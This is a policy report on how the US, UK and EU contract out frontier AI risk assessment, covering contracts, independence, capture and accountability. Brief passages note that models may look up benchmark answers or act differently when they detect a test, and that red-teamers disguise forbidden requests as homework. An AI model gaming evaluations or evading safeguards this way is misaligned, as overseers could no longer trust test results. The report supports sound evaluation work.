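# Accountability when governments contract out AI risk assessment

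## What does it mean for a government to contract out AI risk assessment?

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI model could do, how likely that harm is and what would reduce it. Governments want it mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because a model that can write software and teach chemistry might also help someone break into a hospital's network or make a poison. A government contracts out the work when it pays a private firm or non-profit to do part of it, or forms an official partnership with one to do so. This report calls the outside body the contractor and the company that builds the model the developer. An evaluator is anyone who tests a model or assesses its risks, regardless of who pays them.

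### The public bodies

Governments seldom contract out all of their AI risk assessment. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have their own office for this work, and contractors do the parts that the office does not cover.

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was first called the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The words "super intelligence" come from a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and leading unclassified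 tests for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released to the public (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It runs on $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press story (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

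The UK counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A 2025 ministerial letter, *Letter AI Security Institute*, assigned it to build scientific evidence for policymakers on the most serious risks, and left bias and freedom of speech to others. UK AISI advises but does not regulate. The EU's AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it can use a test result against a developer in a way that the other two cannot.

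### From a worry to a decision

NIST's draft guidance from early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the technical work into setting objectives and selecting tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. For a government, someone must also decide beforehand which dangers deserve a test and act afterwards on what the test finds. The full process has five stages: choosing the risks and threat scenarios, building the tests, running them, interpreting the results, and deciding what to do. For example, assessing whether a model could help a novice with dangerous chemistry involves all five.

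"Dangerous chemistry" is too vague to test, so a threat scenario specifies who the attacker is (for example, someone with no laboratory training rather than a graduate chemist), which part of the job the model might help with, and what the attacker would use without the model. The choice of this baseline can largely determine the result before testing begins. The usual baseline is the status quo, such as an internet search, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. The developer of a model called Beam chose a stronger baseline for its biological tests, a similar model that anyone can download, and concluded in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that Beam added nothing material to biological-weapons capability. Both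 baselines are defensible, but Beam might have looked more dangerous if it had been compared with a search engine.

Next, someone has to build the tests. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring. For chemistry, Beam's developer used part of a public benchmark called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, with questions on general chemical knowledge, procurement, synthesis and several other topics. A computer can mark thousands of such answers. But the questions measure knowledge, and the developer concedes that a high score does not by itself show a working ability to make weapons. In red-teaming, another kind of test, people play the attacker and try to get past the model's safeguards, for instance by passing off a forbidden request as homework.

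An uplift study comes closest to answering the question about the novice. Researchers recruit untrained people, give some of them the model and the rest only ordinary resources, and compare how the two groups do, usually on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. The design borrows from randomised medical trials. Such studies are hard to do well. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems at every stage of a study. CAISSI published its draft advice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November, and comments are open until February 2027, so there is no settled American standard for the uplift studies that agencies commission now.

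Testing a model takes a good deal of judgement. A model often does badly under default settings and much better after an evaluator has worked on the prompts, which specialists call capability elicitation. Too little of it makes a dangerous model look harmless. The International Network also warns that models sometimes look up the benchmark's answers online or behave differently when something in the question suggests a test, and that a provider may serve a degraded version of the model without the evaluator noticing. If the chemistry model's safeguards make it refuse every question, the evaluator learns little about what it knows, so developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

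Someone then has to interpret the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of earlier uplift studies, most of them in biology. In a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, those with a model did not do significantly better than those with only the web. If the model had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. In a 2026 study, 57 novices working on a computer were about four times as accurate with a model's help. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, access to a model made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. A reader could find the fourfold gain alarming or the laboratory result reassuring. There is less evidence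 for chemistry, so an interpreter has to reason by analogy from biology, and two competent people could easily disagree.

In the final stage, the government decides how to respond. It might do nothing, ask the developer for stronger safeguards, warn other agencies, or try to delay or restrict the release. This decision is an exercise of public power rather than measurement, and US law reserves some work of that kind for government employees.

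A contractor can become involved at any of these stages. CAISSI's chemistry and biology team develops, runs and interprets evaluations itself, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The International Network's guide for outside evaluators doesn't cover building tests or interpreting results, so a contractor who did only what the guide covers would run tests built by others and leave the interpretation to someone else. Many contracts cover more than that, and a phrase like "an outside firm tested the model" can leave unclear which stages the firm controlled.

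### Why governments buy the work, and on what terms

Few people can test a frontier model well, and developers hire many of them at salaries that civil-service pay scales cannot match. At the end of September 2026, CAISSI's careers page listed six teams, none of which was hiring. An evaluator may also get a model only shortly before its release, and a firm with a trained team can start while an agency is still advertising posts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, with private auditors, the public would not have to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so the argument comes partly from prospective suppliers, but CAISSI's budget makes it hard to dismiss.

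Weapons risks pose an additional problem because some of the knowledge needed to assess them is secret. People who know what makes a chemical agent hard to produce tend to work in weapons laboratories, defence contractors and intelligence agencies, and a small AI testing office cannot expect to employ many of them. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI therefore provide for testing in classified settings, where evaluators from across the government can take part.

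How much a government can demand of an outside body depends on the legal form of the arrangement. Under a procurement contract, the government buys a defined service, such as a set of chemistry questions or a finished report, and can refuse to pay for bad work. Under a standing agreement with task orders, the two parties agree on general terms once, and the agency then issues an order for each job. This suits AI risk assessment because new models are released at short notice.

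A joint research agreement gives the government less leverage. Under the American version, the cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a shared project but not money, so the government has no payment to withhold. CAISI has signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit, according to NIST. A grant does involve money, but the recipient largely designs the work. The $6 million that NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University in 2024 for a centre on AI testing and evaluation was similar to a grant.

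The United States also has federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are privately run bodies that work for a government sponsor under limits on outside work. An FFRDC can see secrets and companies' confidential data partly because these limits stop it from competing with those companies for business. A reader cannot tell from an organisation's name which of these terms apply. MITRE, a non-profit that runs several FFRDCs, has also agreed with NIST to set up AI centres meant to help American companies make high-value products. MITRE is bringing its own AI laboratory and security tools to the centres.

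In the arrangements above, the evaluator works for the state or alongside it, but developers pay for much of the testing of frontier models. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A government that relies on such a report is relying on an evaluator under contract to the developer. If the government pays the evaluator instead, it becomes the client, but where cooperation is voluntary, as it is with CAISSI, the developer still controls access to any model it has not released.

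### Independence, capture and accountability

An evaluator is independent if it can reach and report a finding without gaining or losing from the result. Money from the developer is the obvious threat. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. Political influence matters more when the state is paying, because an agency that has just praised a model, or badly wants to restrict one, is a client that prefers a particular result.

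Capture occurs when such pressures gradually shift a public function towards the interests of a private party or the paying client, even without bribery. CAISI evaluates developers' models and also serves as the industry's main point of contact in the US government. Its tasks include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. An official could do both jobs honestly and still find, after a few years, that supporting the industry had influenced their evaluations of its models. The design creates this risk, but that doesn't prove capture has happened.

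The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower and easier to check than the everyday use of the word, which often covers anything admirable in public life. The forum might be a minister, a parliament, a court or an audit office, and it need not be the actor's employer. Consequences must be possible, but they need not be formal or actually follow. For example, an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still get a wrong put right, and bad publicity can end a career.

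This definition excludes some things that agencies call accountability. Publishing a report is not enough, because transparency does not oblige anyone to answer questions from a forum that can judge the answers. Consultation is also excluded, because accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what someone has already done. CAISSI's request for comments on its uplift guidance, for example, lets outsiders shape the rules in advance.

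An evaluator can be fully independent and still accountable to no one. Suppose a non-profit is funded by an endowment from a donor with no stake in AI. It tests a public model and tells a government, free of charge, that the model gives novices no real help with chemistry. The finding is wrong because the staff prompted the model badly. The non-profit was independent, since nobody paid for that finding and nobody there gained from it. But nobody can make it explain the error, and if a journalist asks what went wrong, it can decline to reply. Brundage and colleagues recognize this gap and propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, modeled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

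CAISSI's position is closer to the reverse. It has superiors and a legislature that can question it. In August 2026, the Associated Press reported, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. Its independence is in more doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Either way, the centre would have one more superior, and probably less freedom to report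 findings unwelcome to that superior.

Hiring a contractor adds a link to the chain of accountability. The contractor explains itself to the agency that hired it, the agency explains itself to ministers or to Congress, and voters judge those politicians. A legislature may then question the agency about a finding that the agency's staff did not produce and lack the skills to check.

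## Who assesses frontier AI for governments today, and on what terms?

How often a legislature faces that problem depends on how much of the assessment the agency has bought. In late 2026, United States government staff do much of the country's testing, and the government buys help mainly with chemistry and biology. Developers voluntarily give these staff access to unreleased models. The United Kingdom buys a great many tests, mostly for hacking skills, and seems to run most of them itself. The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the three and has given contractors the widest range of work.

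### The United States

CAISSI, known as CAISI until autumn 2026, tests models before and after release under agreements with their developers, and neither side buys anything from the other. NIST says the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI grew out of earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements' stated aims include "voluntary product improvements" and a better government understanding of international AI competition. A developer whose model tests badly therefore has a reason to fix it but no duty to do so. Specialists from other agencies give feedback on the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the centre convenes.

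The centre's older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models on similar terms. They did not provide for any public transparency about the testing, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and they left out other frontier developers. The May agreements brought in more developers, but NIST's announcement of them contains no promise to publish results.

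Other agencies handle classified testing of AI models' hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must develop classified benchmarks for models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is one of several parties the three departments must consult. The order does not cover chemical or biological testing, which remains with CAISSI.

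A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days end at that limited release, so the government may have the model for longer than that before the public does. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

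The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks. The NSA could have its own staff write the benchmark questions or could hire a firm, in which case the public may never see a contract notice if the work is secret.

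For chemistry and biology, CAISI has publicly turned to outside specialists. On 14 August 2025 NIST signed a basic ordering agreement, a standing agreement under which it can place individual task orders, with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Massachusetts. The agreement has a $3 million ceiling, which is a limit on orders rather than a budget. *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an entry in Federal Compass' commercial database of federal contracts, lists a single order as of December 2025, placed on 17 October for $331,800, or 11% of the ceiling. It gives August 2026 as the agreement's expected end.

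Signature Science, a consulting firm owned by the Southwest Research Institute, announced its own agreement with the centre that October. Signature Science (2025) also mentioned a $3 million ceiling, but it is unclear whether this applies to each contractor or to both combined. The agreement is for developing benchmarks, but the firm also offers laboratory uplift studies and red-teaming, which it markets to developers too, and it expects the centre to draw on its wider consulting work. CAISSI might order a list of questions one month and a human trial the next. These would involve very different degrees of reliance on the contractor, and which one the centre had chosen could not be inferred from the agreement's value.

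The centre has also looked for companies to run models for it. Closed models normally stay on their developers' computers, but an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has to run somewhere else. Early in 2026 NIST asked firms whether they could get newly released open-weight models working quickly, show that the models ran accurately, and handle sudden increases in use, as Hansen reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. NIST also did not want the host to retain test data, which is sensible because a host that kept the prompts would have a copy of the government's questions. NIST hoped to make an award by the end of June 2026. The host would have no say in interpreting the results, but it could make them inaccurate by running the model badly.

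### The United Kingdom

UK AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), publishes notices of the contracts it awards, the earliest of which predate the institute's current name. In September 2023, DSIT awarded the security firm Trail of Bits £406,100 for six weeks of work on cyber evaluations for the institute, then called the Foundation Model Taskforce (DSIT, 2023).

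Most of the later purchases also concern hacking. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. DSIT hired the AI security company Gray Swan for about £440,000 to create a series of these exercises that would stay private (DSIT, 2024). It paid Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, another £545,000 to design and build more (DSIT, 2025).

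A cyber range is more elaborate because it imitates a whole computer network. Hack the Box, a company known for hacking exercises, won £590,500 to build ranges resembling critical national infrastructure, under DSIT's *Cyber Evaluations*. SpecOpsInc, a Seattle firm, received £999,600 for a contract that ran for seven weeks in spring 2025. Under the specification in Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, the firm had to supply three things for every task: a worked solution to prove that the task was possible, an automatic grader, and an estimate of the human expertise required. The firm was not allowed to try the tasks on any model that logged its inputs, presumably so that no developer could train on them.

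These firms built tests, and the institute appears to run them. Hack the Box had to make its ranges work with Inspect, UK AISI's own testing software, and SpecOpsInc did not have to build an AI agent to attempt its tasks. An institute that has the solutions, the grader and the software can repeat a test without the contractor's help, and can discover if the test was poor.

A few contracts start earlier, with deciding which risks to assess. Under DSIT's *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research* (2024), Pattern Labs received about £459,000 to plan a "comprehensive suite" of evaluations for catastrophic misuse, justify calling it comprehensive, and design the tests. Faculty, a British AI company, received £298,630 to study how attackers might get past the safeguards of selected closed models. DSIT (2024) said it wanted "a significant strategic collaborator" that would contribute directly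 to the institute's understanding of system security. If Faculty missed a method of attack, the institute might never have thought to test for it.

In late 2024 the institute also wanted to "massively increase" its stock of tests. DSIT contracted a company called Smarter Society to administer a fund for external evaluations, for £2.3 million from October 2024 to March 2025 (DSIT, 2025). This added another link to the chain of accountability, because an administrator stood between the institute and whoever wrote the tests.

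The largest British award, worth £5 million, went to Rethink Priorities UK on 1 July 2025. It covers evaluations and research on cyber capabilities and autonomous capabilities (what a model can do without step-by-step instructions). Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized, so there is a market for this work. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) weighted quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value at 10%. Independence from developers was not a separate criterion, though the department could have considered it under quality. The task, "high quality research and evaluations" to support key decision-makers, is much vaguer than the one SpecOpsInc received. That wording would cover a set of puzzles, but also advice on how serious a risk is and what to do about it.

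Other purchases are harder to classify. UK AISI received two bids and hired Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, to find human participants, according to Find Tender's *AI Security Institute*. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) sought a "technical specialist organisation" to find and recruit experts for the International AI Safety Report, a research review that the British government supports. Another supplier took on this work for £720,000. The contract involves no testing, but the supplier helped find the people who interpret the evidence for many governments.

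The third and cheapest is a check on the institute itself. In October 2025 UK AISI hired SaferAI, a French non-profit, for £63,542.92 to review its risk assessment methods. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records one bidder and gives "absence of competition for technical reason" as the grounds for skipping a competition. The institute deserves credit for asking an outsider to review its methods, but it chose and paid the reviewer, so the arrangement is closer to consultancy than to inspection.

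The buying has continued in 2026. Contracts Finder (2026) lists a UK AISI research contract for £348,959 that ran from January to July.

### The European Union

Unlike the other two bodies, the AI Office does not depend on developers' goodwill. Since August 2026, developers have had to answer its requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained this in a reply to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the skills to enforce its rules. She said the Office had more than 140 staff and that over 40 worked in its safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

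Forty people cannot cover every risk in the AI Act, and in 2025 the European Commission advertised for help. Its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, cites three articles of the Act. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor compliance, Article 92 lets it evaluate models, and Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The Commission wants contractors to support this enforcement work, particularly risk assessment. The Act has separate rules for appointing experts who may formally evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf.

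The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender at €9.08 million. A July 2025 listing on a Romanian tender site, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), put it at €9.33 million. The reason for the small difference is unclear. The work was divided into six lots, and SamuelK's *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025) gave the planned budget for each. Cyber offence had the largest budget, at €2 million. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks had €1.8 million, as did loss of control, which covers models that deceive people or escape human direction. Harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks such as discrimination had €1.2 million each. The remaining €1.08 million was for software to test models that act as agents.

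Contractors on the five risk lots have broadly the same duties. They hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, specific scenarios and thresholds, and they build new tests that only the Commission will hold. They also fit existing public tests into the same framework and write a standard procedure and a reporting template. On request, they carry out red-teaming, uplift studies and other complex evaluations. Between assignments, they brief the Office on new models, incidents and research. The sixth contractor supplies the testing software, help with cloud computing and a method for using both.

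FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit founded in 2022, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The group will spend three years on threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio (2026) said it will adapt its own tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones for biological threats that existing tests miss, compare models' scores with those of human experts, and build the systems that run the tests. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

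The sociotechnical lot went to Technopolis, a policy consultancy, whose partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Their work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. They have promised a "technical compliance toolkit", among other products, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). The firm earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which guides developers on complying with the Act, so it has now worked on both the guidance and the means of checking compliance. That experience is useful, but it might also make the firm slow to notice faults in the guidance.

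SamuelK, who works for a company that helps bidders, complained before the awards that European AI tenders usually go to consultants who know the paperwork but little about AI. The two results only partly fit that complaint, since a policy consultancy leads one group and AI safety specialists lead the other. He also advised organisations with fewer than 15 staff to find a partner, which may help explain why so many names appear on each bid.

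### What governments keep, and what they spend

Side by side, the main contracts look like this. The EU values are planned budgets rather than final prices.

| Buyer | Contractor | Task | Value | Date | Stage of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | SecureBio | Chemical and biological tests | $3m ceiling; $331,800 ordered by December 2025 | August 2025 | Building tests |
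| CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | Signature Science | Chemical and biological benchmarks | $3m ceiling | October 2025 | Building tests; possibly running them |
| UK AISI's predecessor | Trail of Bits | Cyber evaluations | £406,100 | September–October 2023 | Building tests |
| UK AISI | Gray Swan | Capture-the-flag exercises | £440,000 | June–October 2024 | Building tests |
| UK AISI | Pattern Labs | Plan and design of cyber misuse tests | £459,000 | September 2024–June 2025 | Choosing threats; building tests |
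| UK AISI | Smarter Society | Administering a fund for tests | £2.3m | October 2024–March 2025 | Building tests, through others |
| UK AISI | Faculty | Ways around models' safeguards | £298,630 | November 2024–March 2025 | Choosing threats |
| UK AISI | Rethink Priorities | Capture-the-flag exercises | £545,000 | December 2024–September 2025 | Building tests |
| UK AISI | SpecOpsInc | Cyber range tasks and graders | £999,600 | March–April 2025 | Building tests |
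| UK AISI | Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy evaluations and research | £5m | From July 2025 | Building tests; possibly running and interpreting them |
| UK AISI | SaferAI | Review of the institute's methods | £63,543 | October 2025 | Checking the whole process |
| AI Office (EU) | FAR.AI and partners | CBRN risks | €1.8m | Three years from early 2026 | Choosing threats; building and running tests; setting thresholds |
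| AI Office (EU) | Technopolis and partners | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2m | January 2026–end of 2028 | Choosing threats; building and running tests; setting thresholds |
| AI Office (EU) | No lead contractors in the tender notice | Cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation, agent-testing software | €6.08m in total | Tendered in 2025 | As above; software for running tests |

All three governments keep the final decision, and none of these contracts lets a private body restrict a model or order a developer to change it. The governments differ more in who interprets the results. In the United States, CAISI's own team interprets chemistry and biology results, and the NSA's director decides what a cyber score means under the executive order. UK AISI mostly buys evaluation tools and interprets the results itself, though the £5 million contract may be an exception.

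The EU's contractors come closer to making the decision because they help set thresholds, which determine in advance what a score will mean. Suppose a contractor proposes that a model becomes dangerous when it doubles a novice's success rate, and the AI Office agrees. If a model triples that rate two years later, an official will still have to decide what to do, but the agreed threshold will have largely settled whether the result is alarming. The AI Office takes part in the workshops, so the contractor does not set the thresholds alone, but how much the Office contributes will depend on whether its staff know enough to disagree.

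The AI Office does have some ability to check a contractor's work. In July 2025, it and two other members of the international network of AI testing bodies ran the cybersecurity tests on AI agents in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). By September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had two frontier models to test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The EU can therefore best question a contractor's work in cybersecurity. There is less sign of in-house strength in biology, where the Office will rely on FAR.AI's group.

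The contracts are small relative to the public bodies' budgets, at least in the United States and Britain. SecureBio's one order equals about 3% of CAISSI's $10 million annual budget. The American share could be much larger: if each of the two contractors has its own ceiling and CAISSI reached both within a year, it would spend $6 million, or 60% of its budget. The British contracts for tests, research and reviews total about £11.5 million since September 2023, excluding Prolific's fee, or roughly £4 million a year. The Associated Press comparison with CAISSI implies that UK AISI gets around $80 million (some £60 million) a year, which would put the contracted share near 7%. Any contracts missing from the list would raise that share.

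The EU probably relies more on contractors. Its tender averages about €3 million a year. If each of the 40 people in the safety unit costs the Commission €100,000 to €150,000 a year, which is only a guess, the unit's payroll is €4 million to €6 million. The contractors would then receive at least half as much as the in-house team.

Contract value is an imperfect guide to influence, however. Faculty's contract was one of the cheapest, but it concerned which attacks the institute should take seriously. The same few specialists are also involved with more than one government. SecureBio works for both the American centre and the AI Office, and SaferAI reviewed the British institute's methods shortly before joining the European CBRN group. Shared suppliers make it easier for governments to compare results. But if SecureBio is wrong about what makes a virus hard to grow, the American centre and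 the AI Office could both adopt its mistake, and each might take the other's agreement as confirmation.

### What the notices leave out

Britain publishes the most about its contracts, but the public would still struggle to follow them. DSIT published the Smarter Society notice in October 2025, a year after the award and six months after the work had ended. The notice for Rethink Priorities' £545,000 contract came out two days after the contract ended. Parliament could hardly have questioned either contract while it was under way. DSIT can publish sooner, as its notice for Faculty's contract appeared two days after the work began.

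Some notices are also hard to find. The one for SaferAI's review of the institute's methods is titled "Justification", apparently a form-filling error. Gray Swan appears as "Grey Swan", and Rethink Priorities as "Rethinks Priorities" with an address in San Francisco. A researcher who searched for the correct names could miss both contracts. There is no reason to suspect anything worse than clerical errors, but they make it harder to establish which organisations do what work.

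Other omissions matter more. DSIT first estimated the £5 million contract at £2.5 million, and its notice gives no reason for the increase and no end date. In the Smarter Society notice, the department did not identify the people who built the tests or separate what they were paid from the cost of running the fund. The notices for these two contracts, and for Faculty's and SaferAI's, do not show whether the contractor works for developers, who owns the tests, or whether anyone may publish the findings. The contracts themselves may cover all of this. In the United States, the Federal Compass entry for SecureBio's order also leaves out what NIST asked for, though it gives the date and price.

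The British notices name the High Court as the body that can review the award of the £5 million contract, and DSIT, the buyer, as the body that can review SaferAI's. Both reviews concern the procurement, so they are open to a losing bidder who thinks the competition was unfair, but not to a developer or member of the public who thinks the contractor made scientific errors.

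## Why does it matter who chooses and pays the assessor?

If outsiders cannot challenge a contractor's science, a government has to trust that the contractor had good reasons to get it right. Most people who test AI models probably want to get it right. But their employer also has to cover its costs and win its next contract, and either pressure can make a report less careful or less candid. Economists have studied these pressures in prisons, factories and local governments, where results are easier to check than in AI.

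### What a contract leaves out

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should provide a service with its own staff and when it should hire a firm. They argue that the choice would make no difference if the government could write everything it wanted into an enforceable contract. Real contracts leave things out, so it matters who makes the decisions the contract does not cover.

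In their model, whoever runs the service can put effort, e, into cutting costs. This saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), without breaching the contract. A contractor keeps the whole saving, and the government bears the whole loss of quality. The contractor therefore keeps cutting until another pound's worth of effort saves only a pound, or c′(e) = 1. The best stopping point for society is earlier, at c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, where the extra saving minus the extra loss of quality just covers the extra effort.

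Government employees make the opposite mistake. They need permission to change anything, so they must bargain with their superiors over the net gain, c(e) − b(e), and get only a fraction of it. They take the loss of quality into account but have little reason to look for savings.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that c(e) = 20√e and b(e) = e, in thousands of pounds, and that an employee receives a quarter of any net gain.

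| | Effort on cutting costs | Saving | Quality lost | Saving minus lost quality and effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Contractor | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Government employee | 4 | 40 | 4 | 32 |

The contractor saves the most money, but the lost quality and the effort spent cutting costs cancel out the saving. If cutting costs did not harm quality, the contractor would cut them by the ideal amount, while the employee would still cut them too little.

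The provider can also work on improving quality. A contractor with a better method can sell it to the government and keep about half of the gain, which is at least as much as an employee would get. In the model, contractors always cost less than government staff, but their quality can be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues favour contractors for weapons, because innovation matters a great deal and a buyer can specify how a weapon must perform. They lean towards government staff for prisons, where a firm can hire cheaper, less qualified guards without breaking its contract.

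AI testing has something in common with both. Building a test is a bit like building a weapon, in that the British government could require SpecOpsInc to supply a worked solution and an automatic grader with every task, then check that both worked. Thoroughness is much harder to specify. A contract can set the number of tasks, attempts and days, but it can't easily require testers to keep looking after their first few ideas have failed. A report that a model showed no dangerous ability reads the same whether the testers tried everything or stopped early, so searching less thoroughly tends to make a model look safer, even if nobody wanted that result. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists a similar hazard, in which auditors without the knowledge or capacity for rigorous testing pass a system on more counts than their work can justify.

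Two of the model's assumptions probably make contracting look better than it is in this case. Hart and colleagues assume that the government can see the loss of quality, even though it could not prove it in court, but an agency that lacks the skills to check a test may not see it. They also assume that a further cost cut never destroys more value than it saves, which is doubtful if the cut removes a week of testing that would have revealed that a model could help someone make a poison. However, testers need new methods for each generation of models, so the innovation argument for contracting is as strong here as it is for weapons.

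### The price of an unwelcome finding

A contractor that has done thorough work still has to decide how to report it. Suppose a firm has a 90% chance of winning future work worth £2 million to it if its report pleases the client, but only a 60% chance if it reports an unwelcome finding. Reporting such a finding would then cost the firm £0.6 million on average (0.3 × £2 million).

A penalty for false reports could offset this, but only if somebody is likely to catch them. The penalty has to exceed the cost of honesty divided by the chance of detection. With a 10% chance of detection, it must be more than £6 million, and with a 50% chance, more than £1.2 million. A £6 million fine would exceed the value of the largest British contract for AI testing, which is £5 million, and a small non-profit could not pay it. If the only punishment is losing the renewal, a caught firm loses expected work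 worth £1.8 million (0.9 × £2 million), so the chance of detection would have to be above one in three.

A firm can skew an assessment without lying, by picking the more convenient of two defensible baselines or putting the worrying result deep in the report. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022), a study of Italian municipal auditors, cites earlier work suggesting that auditors are likely to be unconsciously biased towards whoever hires them. Penalties do little to prevent unconscious bias, because auditors do not notice it.

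The bias can also work against the developer. A ministry trying to attract AI companies may want a reassuring result, while an agency seeking a bigger budget may want an alarming one. The contractor may prefer an alarming result too, since it creates demand for more tests. A reader who doesn't know what the client wanted can't correct for the bias by discounting every finding in the same direction.

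### Capture by industry, client or contractor

A company under assessment can capture an evaluator even when someone else pays for the report. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) concludes that having a public body appoint private auditors reduces conflicts of interest but does not remove them if the developer buys other services from the same auditor. A firm that tests a model for a government in March and hopes to sell the model's developer a safety review in June has a reason to please the developer as well as the government.

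The client that pays an evaluator can also capture it, which is harder to spot because no company has to benefit. Italian mayors, for example, used to choose the auditors who checked their own towns' accounts. An AI agency is in a similar position when it picks and pays the reviewer of its own methods, as UK AISI did with SaferAI, though UK AISI sought that review voluntarily, while the towns' audits were mandatory.

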